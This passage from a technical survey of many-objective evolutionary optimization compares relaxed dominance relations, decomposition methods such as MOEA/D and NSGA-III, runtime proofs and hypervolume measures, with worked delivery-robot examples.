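Counting can also produce cycles. Suppose E scores (9, 6, 3), F scores (6, 3, 9) and G scores (3, 9, 6). E beats F on speed and clearance, F beats G on speed and crossing safety, and G beats E on clearance and crossing safety. With k = 0.5 or higher, each policy dominates the next, so none is best. The same pattern with m objectives gives a cycle of m solutions, each better than the next on all objectives but one. This becomes a dominance cycle when k is at least 1/(m − 1), which is only 0.11 for ten objectives.

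The "favour" relation of Drechsler and colleagues ranks one solution above another if it is better on more objectives, and treats all the solutions in a cycle as equal. Corne and Knowles applied it to a travelling salesman problem, using 1,000 random populations of 50 solutions for each number of objectives. It rarely separated the solutions much, and it separated them less as the number of objectives grew.

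Corne and Knowles also tested di Pierro's method, which ranks a solution by the smallest z for which no other solution dominates it on any subset of z objectives. Take the minimized vectors (1, 3, 6), (2, 2, 9) and (5, 4, 5). All three are non-dominated on the full set of objectives, but only the first remains non-dominated on every pair, so it ranks highest. The method produced more distinct ranks than the favour relation, but Corne and Knowles knew no efficient way to calculate them and considered it unusable beyond about 20 objectives.

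Di Pierro's method is called "k-optimality", a name also used for optimality under Farina and Amato's counting rule. In *k-Pareto Optimality for Many-Objective Genetic Optimization*, Ruppert, Aleksandrova and Engel use a similar name for a different method, which ranks a solution by how many others dominate it or by its probability of being dominated.

### Volumes and average ranks

Le and Landa-Silva's volume dominance takes the size of differences into account without depending on units. It subtracts a reference point from a solution's scores and multiplies the results to get a volume. For maximized objectives and a reference point of zero, C has a volume of 5 × 6 × 8 = 240 and B has 210. The region that both dominate has a volume of 5 × 6 × 5 = 150. C volume-dominates B if the difference between their volumes divided by this shared volume, 30/150 = 0.2, exceeds a chosen threshold. Changing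 the units of an objective multiplies all three volumes by the same factor, so the result stays the same. But a score near the reference point on any one objective makes the product small, which heavily penalizes extreme solutions. Le and Landa-Silva tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 on a knapsack problem with four objectives. In one of their three algorithms, low thresholds reduced the final hypervolume, especially in longer runs.

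Bentley and Wakefield's average ranking orders the solutions separately on each objective and adds up their positions, so the lowest total is best. B is second on speed, first on clearance and third at crossings, for a total of 6. C totals 7, A totals 8 and D totals 9. The comparison below shows how each relation treats the four policies. Control of the dominance area is applied to their shortfalls from ten, which are minimized.

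| Relation | Policies that remain | Can two or more solutions dominate one another in a cycle? | Does changing an objective's units matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | A, B, C, D | No | No |
| α-domination, all rates 0.2 | A, B, C | No | Yes, unless the rates change too |
| Additive ε-dominance, tolerance 1 | A, C | Yes | Yes, unless the tolerance changes too |
| Control of dominance area, S = 0.4 | A, B, C | No | Yes |
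| Counting, k = 0.5 | B | Yes | No |
| Volume dominance, threshold 0.1 | C | No | No, if the reference point changes too |
| Average ranking | All, in the order B, C, A, D | No | No |

Average ranking can order two solutions differently depending on which others are present. Adding policies that score (8, 1, 6) and (3, 9, 7) puts C ahead of B, because both new policies rank between B and C on the crossings objective but not on the other two. With only two objectives, average ranking can't separate non-dominated solutions, because their order on one objective is the reverse of their order on the other, which makes all the totals equal.

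Corne and Knowles compared seven ways of choosing parents on travelling salesman problems with 5, 10, 15 and 20 objectives and five levels of conflict between the objectives. They ran each method 20 times per setting and judged pairs of methods by the share of each one's final archive that the other's solutions dominated or equalled. Average ranking, applied only to non-dominated solutions, beat all six alternatives in 19 of the 20 settings. Di Pierro's method usually came second.

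The exception was the setting with 20 objectives and the most conflict, where no method beat choosing parents at random. Results on a scheduling problem were similar, with more of these exceptions. Adding up normalized objective values did worse than random choice in all ten travelling salesman settings with five or ten objectives. Corne and Knowles suggest that the sum concentrates the search on compromises near the centre of the front, and that this region makes up a smaller part of the front as the number of objectives grows. Their comparison covers only two kinds of problem and one performance measure, so it gives limited support for average ranking elsewhere.

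### Compensation grows with the number of objectives

α-domination adds up the gains on all the other objectives, so a fixed rate becomes more permissive as the number of objectives grows. Suppose all rates are 0.1, and a new policy loses 0.2 on one maximized objective but gains 0.25 on each of the others. With three objectives, the gains don't outweigh the loss: −0.2 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.25 = −0.15. With ten, they do: −0.2 + 0.1 × 9 × 0.25 = 0.025. None of the individual gains is any larger than before.

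With m objectives and a rate of α, equal gains on all but one objective can offset a loss on the remaining one of up to α(m − 1) times the size of each gain. At a rate of 0.1, this limit is 20% of each gain with three objectives and 90% with ten. Keeping it at 20% with ten objectives would require a rate of about 0.022.

This accumulation also largely explains why relaxation restores selection pressure. If scores are independent and normally distributed, a rate of 0.1 raises the share of random pairs in which one solution dominates the other from 25% to 35% with three objectives, and from 0.2% to about 5.6% with ten. But gains on different objectives count separately even if those objectives measure the same thing. If the operator scores pedestrian clearance in nine slightly different ways, one improvement in clearance can count nine times against a loss at crossings.

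Gains add up more slowly under control of the dominance area. If the other m − 1 objectives all have the same value, an equal gain on each counts √(m − 1) times, or three times instead of nine with ten objectives. ε-dominance doesn't add gains together, but it can ignore losses on many objectives at once. With ten objectives, a policy that is slightly better on one can ε-dominate another even if it is worse by the full tolerance on the other nine.

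### Extreme solutions and resistant ones

Ikeda and colleagues don't consider losing extreme trade-offs a serious drawback, since a person might not choose them anyway. Wang and colleagues disagree. They say these boundary solutions can be the best candidates for someone who cares mainly about one or a few objectives, and cite satellite mission planning and software engineering as fields where keeping them matters.

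How much of the front a relation removes depends on the front's shape. With a tolerance of 0.06 on Wang and colleagues' sharply curved front, as in their example, the point (0.06, 0.065) near the middle ε-dominates the end (0, 1). α-domination removes the ends of this front at any positive rate, because the front is so steep there. At a rate of 1/100, the most extreme points left are about (0.001, 0.46) and (0.46, 0.001), so more than half of each objective's range is lost. In Ikeda and colleagues' example, the same rate removed only 2% of the Pareto set.

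On a front that curves the other way, α-domination can keep the ends and remove solutions next to them. With two objectives, the front of DTLZ2 is a quarter circle, and a rate of 1/3 leaves only its two end points and the middle 18% of the arc. A user who doesn't know the shape of the front therefore can't tell which trade-offs a given rate will remove.

Wang and colleagues built a three-objective problem that has both a sharply curved front and regions of dominance-resistant solutions. Increasing ε removed the resistant solutions but left far fewer solutions overall, nearly all near the centre of the front, while decreasing ε kept the resistant ones. A version of NSGA-II that partly averages the objectives had the same difficulty. With ε fixed at 0.06, ε-MOEA's average hypervolume fell from 1.05 with three objectives to 0.19 with five and zero with eight or ten.

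Liu and colleagues designed angle dominance to keep boundary solutions. It replaces each minimized score f_i with an angle whose tangent is √(Σ f_j²)/(K·z_i − f_i), where the sum excludes objective i, z_i is the worst value in the population and K is a constant above 1. Smaller angles are better. On Wang and colleagues' front, the end (0, 1) has an angle of zero for the second objective, so the middle can't dominate it. With K = 2 and worst values of 400, 400 and 2,500, (12, 6) still dominates (8, 40) in Ikeda and colleagues' example. Users must still choose K, although Liu and colleagues present the relation as free of parameter tuning. One very poor solution can also change z_i and therefore the angles of all the others.

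Even a relation that gets both examples right can't do so in general, because it is impossible to tell from scores alone whether a solution is resistant or Pareto optimal. If a gentler grip would leave its driving unchanged, the policy that drives well but crushes half its parcels is resistant, and the search should discard it. If driving that well somehow requires the tight grip, the policy is Pareto optimal. Every policy in the population could have the same scores in both cases, so a relation that compares only scores must treat the two cases alike. The search could show that the policy is resistant only by finding another that dominates it, which it hardly ever does.

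## Decomposition and reference directions

Decomposition avoids incomparable solutions by turning a problem with m objectives into many single-objective problems, which one run works on together. For each problem, a scalarizing function combines a solution's objective values into one score to minimize, using a weight vector with one weight per objective. Each weight vector directs the search toward a different trade-off. For a given weight vector, any two solutions can be ranked unless their scores tie. The search must still find solutions with better scores, which under some scalarizing functions is at least as hard as finding dominating ones.

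### Three scalarizing functions

Zhang and Li (2007) introduced MOEA/D, the standard algorithm of this kind, and tried three functions with it. The formulas below assume that every objective is minimized. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The ideal point z\* consists of the best value of each objective, which the search estimates from the best values found so far.

- Weighted sum: w₁f₁ + … + w_m f_m
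- Tchebycheff function: the largest of the m values w_i · |f_i − z\*_i|
- Penalty-based boundary intersection (PBI): d₁ + θ · d₂

PBI treats the weight vector as a reference direction, a ray from the ideal point z\*. The distance d₁ = (f − z\*)·w/‖w‖ measures how far along the ray a solution lies, and d₂ = ‖f − z\* − d₁w/‖w‖‖ measures its distance from the ray. The penalty θ on d₂ is usually 5. A large weight on an objective therefore points the ray towards poor values of that objective, whereas in the Tchebycheff function it favours good values.

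To compare the functions on the four robot policies, we treat each policy's shortfall from ten on each objective as the quantity to minimize. We assume the search has already found a ten on each objective separately, so z\* is zero. With equal weights and θ = 5, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Shortfalls | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff | PBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 7, 6 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 30.8 |
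| B | 4, 3, 5 | 4.00 | 1.67 | 14.0 |
| C | 5, 4, 2 | 3.67 | 1.67 | 17.2 |
| D | 6, 8, 1 | 5.00 | 2.67 | 34.2 |

All three functions rank D last. C has the lowest weighted sum, PBI ranks B first because its shortfalls are more even, and the Tchebycheff function gives B and C the same value.

The functions also differ in which parts of a front they can reach. The weighted sum finds only points where the front bulges towards the ideal point. The front of DTLZ2 curves the other way, so any positive weights lead to one of its m corners, where one objective is 1 and the others are 0. The hypervolumes in Ishibuchi and colleagues' paper on front shapes fit this. With three objectives, the corners alone dominate a volume of 0.331. MOEA/D with the weighted sum averaged 0.332 over 101 runs, while the best algorithm reached 0.744.

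Zhang and Li note that every Pareto-optimal solution minimizes the Tchebycheff function for some weight vector, whatever the shape of the front. They add that every minimizer is Pareto optimal, but this isn't always true, because the function's value depends only on the largest of its m terms. In Ikeda and colleagues' three-objective example, the resistant solution (8, 40) has objective values of 64, 144 and 1,600. With weights of about 0.69 and 0.31 on the first two objectives and one millionth on the third, it ties with the Pareto-optimal solution (8, 0). Wu and colleagues break such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of all the terms to the function.

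Minimizing PBI with a large enough θ leads to the point where the ray meets the front, if the two meet. With three or more objectives, evenly spread rays therefore give much more evenly spread solutions than the Tchebycheff function. But a large θ can also reverse dominance, as Wu and colleagues illustrate. With two objectives, equal weights, an ideal point of zero and θ = 5, the solution (1, 2) dominates (2, 2) but has a PBI value of 5.66, compared with 2.83 for (2, 2), which lies exactly on the ray. Lowering θ fixes this but can reduce coverage of the front, since PBI with θ = 0 ranks solutions as the weighted sum does and misses the same parts.

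### How often a small change is an improvement

Wu and colleagues write that decomposition avoids the loss of selection pressure that affects Pareto dominance. This is true of comparisons between solutions the search already has. But Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues point out in *Effects of Dominance Resistant Solutions* that the scalarizing function affects whether new solutions are more likely to count as improvements.

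Each Tchebycheff function has a ray along which its m terms are equal. For a solution on this ray, a small change lowers the function only if it lowers every term, which means improving all m objectives at once. If the change is equally likely to move the scores in any direction, the chance of this is 1/2^m, the same as for dominance. The chance of improving a weighted sum is 1/2, whatever the number of objectives.

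For PBI, moving at an angle φ to the line back towards the ideal point reduces d₁ in proportion to cos φ and increases d₂ in proportion to sin φ. The move improves the PBI value only if tan φ < 1/θ, which for θ = 5 means an angle below 11.3°. The share of directions within that angle shrinks rapidly as dimensions are added.

| m | Weighted sum | Dominance and Tchebycheff | PBI, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
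| 2 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 18 million |

The last two columns apply only to points on the ray. Away from the ray, a single term determines the Tchebycheff value, so half of all sufficiently small changes improve it, and the same share improves PBI. Improvements become harder to find as the search approaches its target trade-off.

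Experiments on knapsack problems with many objectives follow the order in the table. In results that Ishibuchi and colleagues review, MOEA/D did best with the weighted sum and worst with PBI at θ = 5, while NSGA-II and the Tchebycheff version came in between. Lowering θ to 0.01 improved PBI's results. But on the DTLZ problems, PBI with θ = 5 did much better than both NSGA-II and the Tchebycheff version.

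The narrow cone does little harm on the DTLZ problems because they are built so that changing a distance variable moves a solution only along its ray. About half of these changes therefore improve PBI, regardless of the number of objectives. The changes that improve PBI also produce a dominating solution, so the small size of the dominating region can't be why NSGA-II fails on these problems. Ishibuchi and colleagues attribute the failure to dominance-resistant solutions instead.

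### MOEA/D, step by step

MOEA/D keeps one solution for each weight vector. It relies on similar weight vectors having similar best solutions. For example, a robot policy that works well with 50% of the weight on speed is probably a good starting point when that weight is 45%.

1. **Set up neighbourhoods.** For every weight vector, the algorithm lists the T closest weight vectors, including itself. T is often 20.
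2. **Make a child.** It takes the weight vectors in turn. For each, it picks two neighbours at random, then recombines and mutates their solutions.
3. **Update the ideal point.** If the child has the best value yet on any objective, that value enters z\*.
4. **Share the child.** The algorithm compares the child with each neighbour's current solution, using that neighbour's weights, and replaces every solution that scores worse.
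5. **Update the archive.** A separate list stores the non-dominated solutions found so far, but it has no influence on steps 2 to 4.

Each child takes part in at most T comparisons, so a round takes less computation than NSGA-II's sorting of the whole population. Zhang and Li note that if the neighbourhood size T is very small, the parents are nearly alike and the search explores little, but if T is very large, the parents may be poor solutions for the weights in question.

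Ishibuchi and colleagues describe two drawbacks of sharing children only with neighbours. The algorithm may discard a child that is excellent for a distant weight vector, because it never compares the child with the solution there. A very good child may also replace all its neighbours' solutions, leaving twenty copies of itself in place of twenty different trade-offs. Several later algorithms instead find the reference direction closest to the child, compare the child only with the solutions already attached to that direction, and replace at most one of them.

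### Counting the directions

The usual weight vectors form a regular grid. With m objectives and H divisions, every weight is a multiple of 1/H and the weights in each vector add up to 1, which gives C(H + m − 1, m − 1) vectors. At H = 12, the number of vectors grows from C(14, 2) = 91 for three objectives to C(21, 9) = 293,930 for ten. MOEA/D would need a population of 293,930 for the ten-objective problem.

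Most of these vectors give zero weight to at least one objective. Only C(H − 1, m − 1) vectors have all their weights above zero. At H = 12, there are 55 of them for both three and ten objectives, but they make up 60% of the three-objective grid and 0.02% of the ten-objective grid. At H = 10, a ten-objective grid has 92,378 vectors, and the only one with all its weights above zero gives each objective a weight of 0.1.

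Deb and Jain (2014), in *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm Using Reference-Point-Based Nondominated Sorting Approach, Part I*, therefore combined two coarse grids. For ten objectives, the outer grid has H = 3 and C(12, 9) = 220 vectors. The inner grid has H = 2 and C(11, 9) = 55 vectors, which they move halfway towards the centre by replacing each weight w_i with (w_i + 1/m)/2. Together the grids have 275 vectors, a practical population size.

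However, 275 directions cover a nine-dimensional space only sparsely. Every outer vector has at least seven zeros. Each inner vector has either one weight of 0.55 and nine of 0.05, or two weights of 0.3 and eight of 0.05. The inner vectors lie on the surface of a smaller copy of the weight space, which has half the width in each of the nine dimensions and so 1/512 of the volume. No vectors lie inside that copy or between it and the outer surface.

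A policy with equal shortfalls on all ten objectives lies 45° from the nearest of the 275 directions. An operator who wants a balanced policy would do better to add the equal-shortfall direction by hand, which Deb and Jain's algorithm allows.

### NSGA-III and its variants

Deb and Jain designed NSGA-III to use these directions. Like NSGA-II, it sorts solutions by dominance and admits whole fronts while they fit, but it does not use crowding distance to choose from the first front that does not fit. It fills the remaining places as follows.

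1. **Normalize.** The algorithm subtracts the best value found on each objective. It then finds an extreme solution for each objective, fits a flat surface through these m solutions, and divides each objective by the value at which the surface crosses its axis.
2. **Attach.** It assigns every solution to the reference direction with the smallest perpendicular distance.
3. **Fill the emptiest.** It counts how many solutions already admitted belong to each direction and picks a direction with the lowest count. If the count is zero, it admits the candidate closest to that ray. If the count is higher, it admits one of the direction's candidates at random. A direction without candidates drops out for the round.

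Normalization matters when objectives have different scales. The original MOEA/D does not normalize them, and Ishibuchi and colleagues give this as the reason it did poorly on the WFG problems, where the tenth objective has ten times the range of the first.

The third step favors solutions close to a ray, however far they are from the front, so progress towards the front depends mainly on dominance. Suppose two candidates with normalized scores (2, 2, 0) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) belong to the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has no solution yet. Neither dominates the other. The first is much further from the ideal point, but NSGA-III admits it because it lies exactly on the ray, while the second is 0.1 away. Only a solution with exactly zero on the third objective could dominate the first. Such cases could well be more common with ten objectives, where all 220 outer directions contain zeros.

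The second candidate is better under PBI, with a value of 1.49 against 2.83 for the first. Two variants of NSGA-III use PBI for this purpose. θ-DEA assigns solutions to directions in the same way, then ranks those that share a direction by their PBI values.

*An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm Based on Dominance and Decomposition* (Li, Deb and colleagues, 2015) introduces MOEA/DD, which adds one child at a time and removes one solution after each addition. It chooses which solution to remove by dominance rank first, then by how crowded each direction is, and finally by PBI. A solution that is alone in its direction survives even if it has the worst dominance rank. Li and colleagues accept that this may slow progress towards the front because it keeps unexplored regions open to the search.

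A third algorithm, RVEA, assigns each solution to the reference direction closest to it in angle, then multiplies the solution's distance from the ideal point by a penalty that increases with that angle. The penalty grows during the run, so selection favours closeness to the front early on and spread later.

### Fronts that the directions miss

These algorithms benefit on DTLZ1 to 4 and WFG4 to 9 because the normalized fronts of these problems happen to have the same triangular outline as the grid of weight vectors. Every ray therefore meets the front, and evenly spread rays give a good spread of solutions.

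Ishibuchi and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying every objective by −1, which turns the triangle upside down. They ran eight algorithms 101 times each on 13 test functions with 3, 5, 8 and 10 objectives, and compared average hypervolumes. θ-DEA was best on 27 of the 52 original problems but on only 6 of the 52 negated ones. NSGA-III did best on the negated set, with 19 wins. When they moved the hypervolume reference point further out, which gives more credit for reaching the edges of the front, NSGA-II beat NSGA-III on the negated versions of WFG4 to WFG9.

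After normalization, a flat, upside-down triangular front consists of the points between 0 and 1 on every objective whose scores add up to m − 1. A ray from the ideal point meets this front only if none of its weights exceeds 1/(m − 1). With three objectives, 28 of the 91 usual directions satisfy this. With ten objectives, the limit is 0.11, but each of the 275 two-layer directions has a weight of at least 0.3, so none of them meets the front. PBI with θ = 5 then sends every direction to the edge of the front, leaving the inside empty.

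Negating the objectives changes the front's outline, but as Ishibuchi and colleagues acknowledge, it also enlarges the front, reverses its curvature and moves the best values of the distance variables from 0.5 to the ends of their range. The lost wins therefore can't all be due to rays that miss the front.

Upside-down fronts may be more realistic than triangular ones. At each corner of a triangular front with ten objectives, a solution is the best possible on nine objectives and the worst on the tenth. For the delivery robot, this would mean that it could achieve the best possible score on all nine safety objectives by giving up only speed. At a corner of an upside-down front, a solution is the best on one objective and the worst on the other nine. *Regular Pareto Front Shape is not Realistic* (2019) examined several test problems whose designers had generated the objectives independently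 instead of starting from a chosen front, and found that their fronts were upside-down triangles.

One remedy is a version of MOEA/D with an inverted PBI function, which pushes solutions away from the nadir point, which combines the worst value of each objective on the front, instead of pulling them towards the ideal point. Wu and colleagues keep two populations, one for each approach, and pair up solutions from the two when choosing parents. They report competitive results against nine other algorithms on 130 test instances. In the later *Learning to Decompose*, Wu, Li and colleagues estimate the shape of the front during the run and adapt the reference points to it. But an estimate from a few hundred solutions is probably rough when the front has nine dimensions.

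### Proved guarantees for NSGA-III

In 2023, Wietheger and Doerr published the first proof that NSGA-III can find an entire front. Their proof was for the three-objective version of OneMinMax, the problem on which NSGA-II keeps losing parts of the front. Opris and colleagues extended the analysis to more objectives in 2024.

*Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (Opris, 2026) gives conditions under which NSGA-III never loses a Pareto-optimal vector once it has found one.

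- The population must be at least as large as the largest possible set of mutually incomparable solutions.
- The grid of reference directions must have at least 2 · m^1.5 · f_max divisions.
- The upper values that the algorithm uses for normalization must be at least f_max.

The fine grid keeps different score vectors from sharing a direction, so filling the emptiest directions first gives every vector a place. But the grid is far finer than those used in practice. For OneMinMax with 40 bits and four objectives, f_max is 20 and the grid needs 320 divisions, which produce about 5.6 million directions for a front of 441 points. With ten objectives, it needs 506 divisions, about 6.5 × 10^18 directions and a population of 59,049. These conditions are sufficient, and NSGA-III may work well without them, but the guarantee doesn't cover a run with 275 directions and a population of 276.

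The algorithm is fast under those conditions. The 2024 analysis bounded the expected time to cover the front of OneMinMax by a multiple of n log n generations, where n is the number of bits. Opris improved this bound for any fixed number of objectives. If the population is somewhat larger than the front, the bound on generations falls in proportion to the extra size, so the bound on total evaluations does not increase.

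Opris also proved a matching lower bound for two objectives, which implies that NSGA-III beats NSGA-II by a factor of about μ/n, where μ is the population size. This is surprising because NSGA-II is the standard choice for two objectives. NSGA-III spreads copies evenly over the vectors it has found, while in NSGA-II the number of copies of each is largely random. The advantage is modest, though, because the proof requires μ to exceed n by at most a factor of about √(log n).

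OneMinMax is easy because flipping one bit at a time can cross the whole front. Opris (2026), in *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization*, studied a harder problem, OneJumpZeroJump, which adds a gap of width k before the two ends of each block. To turn a block with k zeros into one with all ones, mutation must flip exactly those k bits at once, because everything in between scores badly. With 40 bits and k = 3, the chance of flipping the right three is about 1 in 64,000. Crossover here takes each bit from either parent with equal probability. If two parents each have three zeros in the block, all in different places, the child has a 1 in 64 chance of receiving a one at all six positions where the parents differ.

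The search must first bring such parents together, so the proved gain is smaller than that comparison suggests. Without crossover, Opris bounds the expected number of generations by a multiple of

m²n · ln(n/m) + m · n^k · (1 + 2n/m)^(m/2)/μ.

With crossover, the bound is a multiple of k · m^(k+1) · n^k · c^k · μ/k!, for some constant c. The factorial makes this second bound much smaller than the first when the gap is wide. It can be exponentially smaller if k is at least of order n/ln n, the number of objectives grows no faster than log n, and the population is about the size of the front. When the gap is narrow, the second bound may be larger, because it grows with the population while the second term of the first bound shrinks.

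Comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that crossover helps, since the search without it might be faster than its bound. Opris provides the missing proof only for four objectives, with a lower bound of order n^k/μ generations without crossover. Opris also changes the algorithm slightly for the analysis, filling up to half of the population with randomly chosen members of the last front. This helps preserve the variety among parents that crossover needs.

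## Hypervolume and other measures for comparing fronts

Each of these algorithms produces a set of solutions, so comparing the algorithms means comparing sets. Pareto dominance can be extended to sets, with P dominating Q if, for every member of Q, some member of P is at least as good on every objective, and the reverse isn't true. With ten objectives, this rarely shows which set is better, because P fails to dominate Q if even one member of Q is not matched or beaten on all ten by some member of P.

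Researchers usually give each set of solutions a single score. The most common score is hypervolume, the volume of objective space that the set dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) states that hypervolume-based measures are the only ones that always give a dominating set a strictly higher score than the set it dominates.

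### A two-objective example

Policies A and B score (9, 3) and (6, 7) on speed and pedestrian clearance. With the reference point at (0, 0), each dominates a rectangle between that point and its own scores. The rectangles overlap, so we cut the combined region into two horizontal slices. The slice up to a clearance of 3 is as wide as A's speed, so its area is 9 × 3 = 27. Only B reaches the slice from 3 to 7, which has an area of 6 × 4 = 24. The hypervolume of the set is the sum of these areas, 51.

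Replacing B with C, which has objective values (5, 6), lowers the hypervolume to 27 + 15 = 42. The set {A, B} dominates {A, C}, so its hypervolume had to be higher. C's rectangle lies inside B's, so {A, C} covers nothing that {A, B} doesn't. B's corner lies outside everything that A and C cover, so {A, B} also covers some extra area. This argument works for any number of objectives, as long as the solution that no member of the other set equals or dominates (here B) is better than the reference point on every objective. However, a higher hypervolume doesn't imply dominance. B alone has a hypervolume of 42 and A alone has 27, but neither dominates the other.

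With three objectives, the slices are slabs, and the base of each slab is a two-objective area like the one above. With m objectives, each base is a hypervolume in m − 1 dimensions, which must be sliced in the same way.

### The cost of an exact value

For n solutions and m objectives, plain slicing takes time of order n^(m−1), or 10^18 steps for 100 solutions and ten objectives. Chan's algorithm, from *Klee's Measure Problem Made Easy*, has the best known bound, of order n^(m/3) times a power of log n, or about 5 million steps for the same set if we ignore logarithms and constants. But Guerreiro and colleagues found no available implementation of it. For seven or more objectives, they recommend the algorithms WFG and QHV, which have worse guarantees but run fast in practice.

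Every exact method slows down so much because calculating hypervolume is #P-hard, as Bringmann and Friedrich (2008) explain in *Approximating the least hypervolume contributor*. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, so no exact algorithm can run in time polynomial in both the number of points n and the number of objectives m unless P = NP.

Approximating the total is much easier. A sampling method gets within a relative error of ε in time proportional to n·m/ε², with a small extra factor for the chance of failure. *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* proves that about n/ε² queries are necessary for any algorithm that can only query the boxes' volumes, sample random points inside them and test whether a box contains a point.

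During a search, however, the best solution to discard is the one with the smallest contribution, meaning the volume that it alone covers. An approximate total isn't enough to identify that solution. If the total is 0.35 and the smallest contribution is 0.0001, a 1% error in the total is 35 times as large as the contribution.

Bringmann and Friedrich prove that this difficulty is fundamental by turning a logical formula into a set of solutions. They divide one solution's box into unit cubes, one for each assignment of true or false to the formula's variables. Each clause becomes another solution, which covers exactly the cubes that violate that clause. The first solution's contribution then equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. Even approximating a contribution within a constant factor is NP-hard, and so is picking a solution whose contribution is at most 1 + ε times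 the smallest.

These results apply as m grows without limit. With ten objectives, the construction can encode only nine variables, which have 512 combinations, so it doesn't show that ten objectives are intractable. Bringmann and Friedrich also give a practical algorithm. It samples points around each solution's exclusive region, estimates every contribution with a margin of error, and stops considering a solution once its contribution is clearly not the smallest. On benchmark data it processed 10,000 solutions with 100 objectives within seconds, though some inputs must take far longer.

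### Timing and sampling experiments

Allmendinger and colleagues compared exact hypervolume calculation with sampling on sets of 1,000 points with 4, 6, 8 and 10 objectives. For exact calculation, they used published running times of two fast algorithms, HBDA-NI and QHV-II. Both algorithms' running times grew exponentially with the number of objectives, but much more slowly with the number of points.

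Their sampling method scatters random points over the unit cube and counts how many the set dominates. They reasoned that the estimate should be precise enough to detect the gain or loss of a few solutions. In their data, a solution's average contribution fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of solutions in the set, so they stopped sampling when the confidence interval was no wider than 5/n. The required number of samples therefore grows with n². For a set of 1,000 solutions, the interval is 0.005 wide, which takes about 154,000 samples at 95% confidence if the set dominates half the cube.

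At that precision, the exact methods were faster with four objectives and about equal with six, while sampling was clearly faster with eight and ten. An interval of 1/n would need 25 times as many samples, and sampling would then be faster only with ten objectives.

Sampling got faster with more objectives on one type of front because the hypervolumes there were close to zero, which made an absolute error of 0.005 easy to achieve. But an estimate with that much error is useless if the true hypervolume is 0.001.

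### How many objectives distort the scale

Tiny hypervolumes are normal with ten objectives. If every objective runs from 0 to 1 and the reference point is at 0, a single policy's hypervolume is the product of its ten scores.

| Policy | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every objective | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 on every objective | 81% | 35% |
| 0.9 on all but one, 0.1 on the last | 9% | 3.9% |

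With two objectives, the balanced 0.5 policy scores almost three times as much as the lopsided one, but with ten, the lopsided policy scores about 40 times as much.

A product also lets small gains on many objectives offset a large loss on one. A policy that scores 0.8 on all ten objectives has a hypervolume of 0.107. If its crossing safety fell to 0.4 while the other nine scores rose to 0.87, its hypervolume would increase to 0.114. With three objectives, gains on the other two could not offset the same loss, because both scores would have to rise to 1.13.

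### Moving the reference point

As with volume dominance, changing an objective's units can't change a ranking if the reference point is converted too, but the distance from the solutions to the reference point matters. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) gives an example in which one minimized objective varies evenly between 0 and 0.00001 and the reference point is at 1.1. A solution in the best 1% on that objective then raises the hypervolume by less than 0.001%.

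Moving the reference point can also reverse a ranking. In a two-objective example from *Dominance Move* (2017), one set has a hypervolume of 44 and another 40 when the reference point is (11, 9), but 48 and 49 when it is (10, 11).

With ten objectives, the effect can be far larger. Suppose one method returns a single balanced policy that scores 0.9 on every objective, and another returns ten specialists, each with a perfect score on nine objectives and zero on the remaining one. With the reference point at 0, the balanced policy covers 35% of the cube and the specialists cover none of it.

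*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule, which is to put the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the front, for example by 10%. With ten objectives and the reference point at −0.1, the balanced policy covers a volume of 1, while the specialists together cover more, 1.1^10 − 1 = 1.59. With two objectives, the specialists would cover only 0.21, and the balanced policy would still cover 1. The specialists cover more than the balanced policy only when there are at least eight objectives.

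Each corner of an upside-down front scores zero on nine objectives. With the same reference point, it covers a hypervolume of only about a billionth of a unit, so finding it adds almost nothing to a method's total.

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* warns that when algorithms differ greatly in quality, the usual rules for choosing a reference point can leave the weaker algorithms' solutions beyond it, where they add nothing to the hypervolume. It instead draws a random sample of solutions and places the reference point slightly beyond the worst values among the non-dominated ones. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends basing the reference point on a justified estimate of each objective's attainable range and constructing it the same way for every set.

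Every reference point used to calculate hypervolume favours a particular spread of solutions. Guerreiro and colleagues report that on a flat two-objective front, the set of a given size with the highest hypervolume is evenly spaced between two outer points, and that the reference point helps determine where they lie. Researchers know little about which spread hypervolume favours for three or more objectives.

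### Using hypervolume to guide a search

SMS-EMOA, which Beume, Naujoks and Emmerich introduced in 2007, uses hypervolume in place of NSGA-II's crowding distance. It creates one child at a time, adds it to the population, and sorts the solutions by dominance. It then removes the solution in the last front that contributes the least hypervolume.

On all three robot objectives, with the reference point at zero, the hypervolume contributions are 36 for A, 48 for B, 66 for C and 8 for D, so SMS-EMOA would drop D, whereas NSGA-II dropped C. But with the reference point at −20 on every objective, C's contribution is the smallest of the four at 366, compared with 528 for D, so SMS-EMOA would drop C, as NSGA-II did.

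Zheng and Doerr (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of the SMS-EMOA for Many-Objective Optimization*, proved that SMS-EMOA never loses a Pareto-optimal vector if every solution beats the reference point on all objectives and the population is at least as large as the largest possible set of mutually incomparable solutions. After adding a child, the algorithm removes a solution from a later front if there is one. Otherwise, the first front contains the whole population and the child. It then has more members than there can be mutually incomparable solutions, so at least two have the same scores. Only such duplicates have a hypervolume contribution of zero, so the algorithm removes one of them.

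The necessary population can be much larger than the front. Zheng and Doerr give a four-objective example on strings of n bits. Its front has nine points, but it has at least n/4 − 1 mutually incomparable solutions, or 99 when n = 400.

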